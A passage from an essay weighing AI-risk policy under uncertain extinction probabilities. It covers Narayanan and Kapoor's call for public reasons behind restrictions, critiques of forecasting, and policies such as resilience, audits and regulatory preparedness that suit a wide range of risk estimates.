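People who put the risk at 0.1% and at 10% can agree to hire the inspectors and reject the halt, but not on whether to require licences. Averaging over the range doesn't settle this, because the average depends on how likely each part of the range is. If every probability between 0.1% and 10% is equally plausible, the average is about 5%, and the government should require licences. If the risk is as likely to be between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, and likewise for any two smaller ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, the average is about 2.1%, and the government shouldn't require them.

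The other inputs are guesses as well. If the inspectors remove only 2% of the risk, their threshold rises to 0.125%, which is just inside the range, so the choice is no longer quite settled. A measure could even increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would raise it.

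The size of the loss matters just as much. If the government counts a catastrophe as ten times worse, the halt becomes worthwhile at a probability of 2%, and the range no longer rules it out. Some people consider extinction almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. On that view, nearly any measure that might help prevent it is justified, however small the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell makes it rational to believe in God.

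### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting extinction as research, and they accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find the forecasts helpful. They object to governments using them to justify burdensome policies. Someone who offers odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, since people can decline the bet. But a government that bans the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and run, forces people to give something up. Narayanan and Kapoor think the government must be able to explain why, and that a free state shouldn't restrict people because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. When less is at stake, as in preparing for job losses, they think forecasts of AI milestones can inform policy even if not everyone accepts them.

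An employee of a forecasting site replied that they too were making forecasts, since they had said that restrictions would probably increase the risk and had recommended policies that would help even if the risk was "negligible". These statements don't specify how much the risk would increase or how small "negligible" is. People understand such words very differently, but a number can be compared with other numbers and with what happens. The employee also cited the site's forecasts about the war in Ukraine. In December 2021, its forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade before 2023, and they raised it to 70% about two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still ruling it out.

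Stating numbers does expose mistakes. The employee's own example has a sceptic who puts extinction by AI at one in a million. She thinks there is a 1% chance of a hugely disruptive cyberattack using AI, which would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. But those figures can't all be right, because the possibility of the attack alone contributes

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000,

ten times her total. Nobody could have found this inconsistency if she had just said "almost certainly not".

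However, consistent numbers can still be wrong. The Ukraine forecasts also concerned an event that people could observe within months, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for such questions. The employee is right that a minister who rejects a restriction is relying on some view of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. That is a good reason to publish the forecast and the reasoning behind it, but it doesn't give the public a reason to believe the forecast.

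The principle about reasonable disagreement has a similar problem. Reasonable people can reject the belief that AI is safe as well as the belief that it is dangerous. If it isn't safe, a company that builds it puts them at risk without their consent. Requiring public reasons for restrictions protects the company's freedom but doesn't establish what the company owes everyone else.

In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor place policies on a sliding scale. They want stronger justification for a measure if it responds to harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild, and they allow that limiting access to advanced systems may help for a short time. They expect stricter controls to gain only a few months, because open models are close behind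 the best closed ones, and to need constant tightening. These expectations are also forecasts, but people can check them much sooner than a forecast of extinction.

### Policies that need less of a forecast

Both sides could look for policies that make sense across the whole range. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. For instance, governments could require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals find weaknesses in their software. These measures would help against human attackers even if AI added little to the danger.

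Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare to regulate without yet imposing heavy rules. They recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, the capacity to test new systems, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Building that capacity takes years, so a government that waits for clear evidence may start too late. Their argument still needs a forecast, but only a modest one, that transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years. They go too far in claiming that virtually anything that slightly improves the odds would be worth its cost, because a measure that only slightly reduces a small risk can easily cost more than it saves.

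In *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, chose twenty policies for Europe that performed well in all five of its scenarios, which include a race between the United States and China and a world of international cooperation. These policies may still fail in a future that the scenarios don't cover.

People can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. *Bridging the gap* calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea it borrows from law. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* came close to one in a joint article. Both sides agreed that companies should be open about their systems and submit to independent audits, that governments should be able to track AI progress, and that AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own.

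Some public statements from 2026 also call for less than their tone might suggest. More than a thousand researchers and employees of AI companies and other organisations signed *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Criminal Law Library Blog, it calls for governments to help develop ways of keeping future AI under human oversight, but not for a halt. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could support that as easily as someone who puts it at 20%. Görgen's *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026) describes *We Must Act Now*, which has more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, but is only four sentences long. That leaves little room for reasons, and distinguished signatories can't substitute for reasons if nobody is skilled at judging transformative AI.

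Some choices fall outside any such agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if AI is a normal technology, releasing powerful open models would help by giving defenders better tools and preventing a few companies from holding all the power. They also acknowledge that such models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend cautiously allowing releases for now and being ready to change course. That advice is reasonable for someone who thinks the risk is 0.1%, but someone who thinks it is 10% will object that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.
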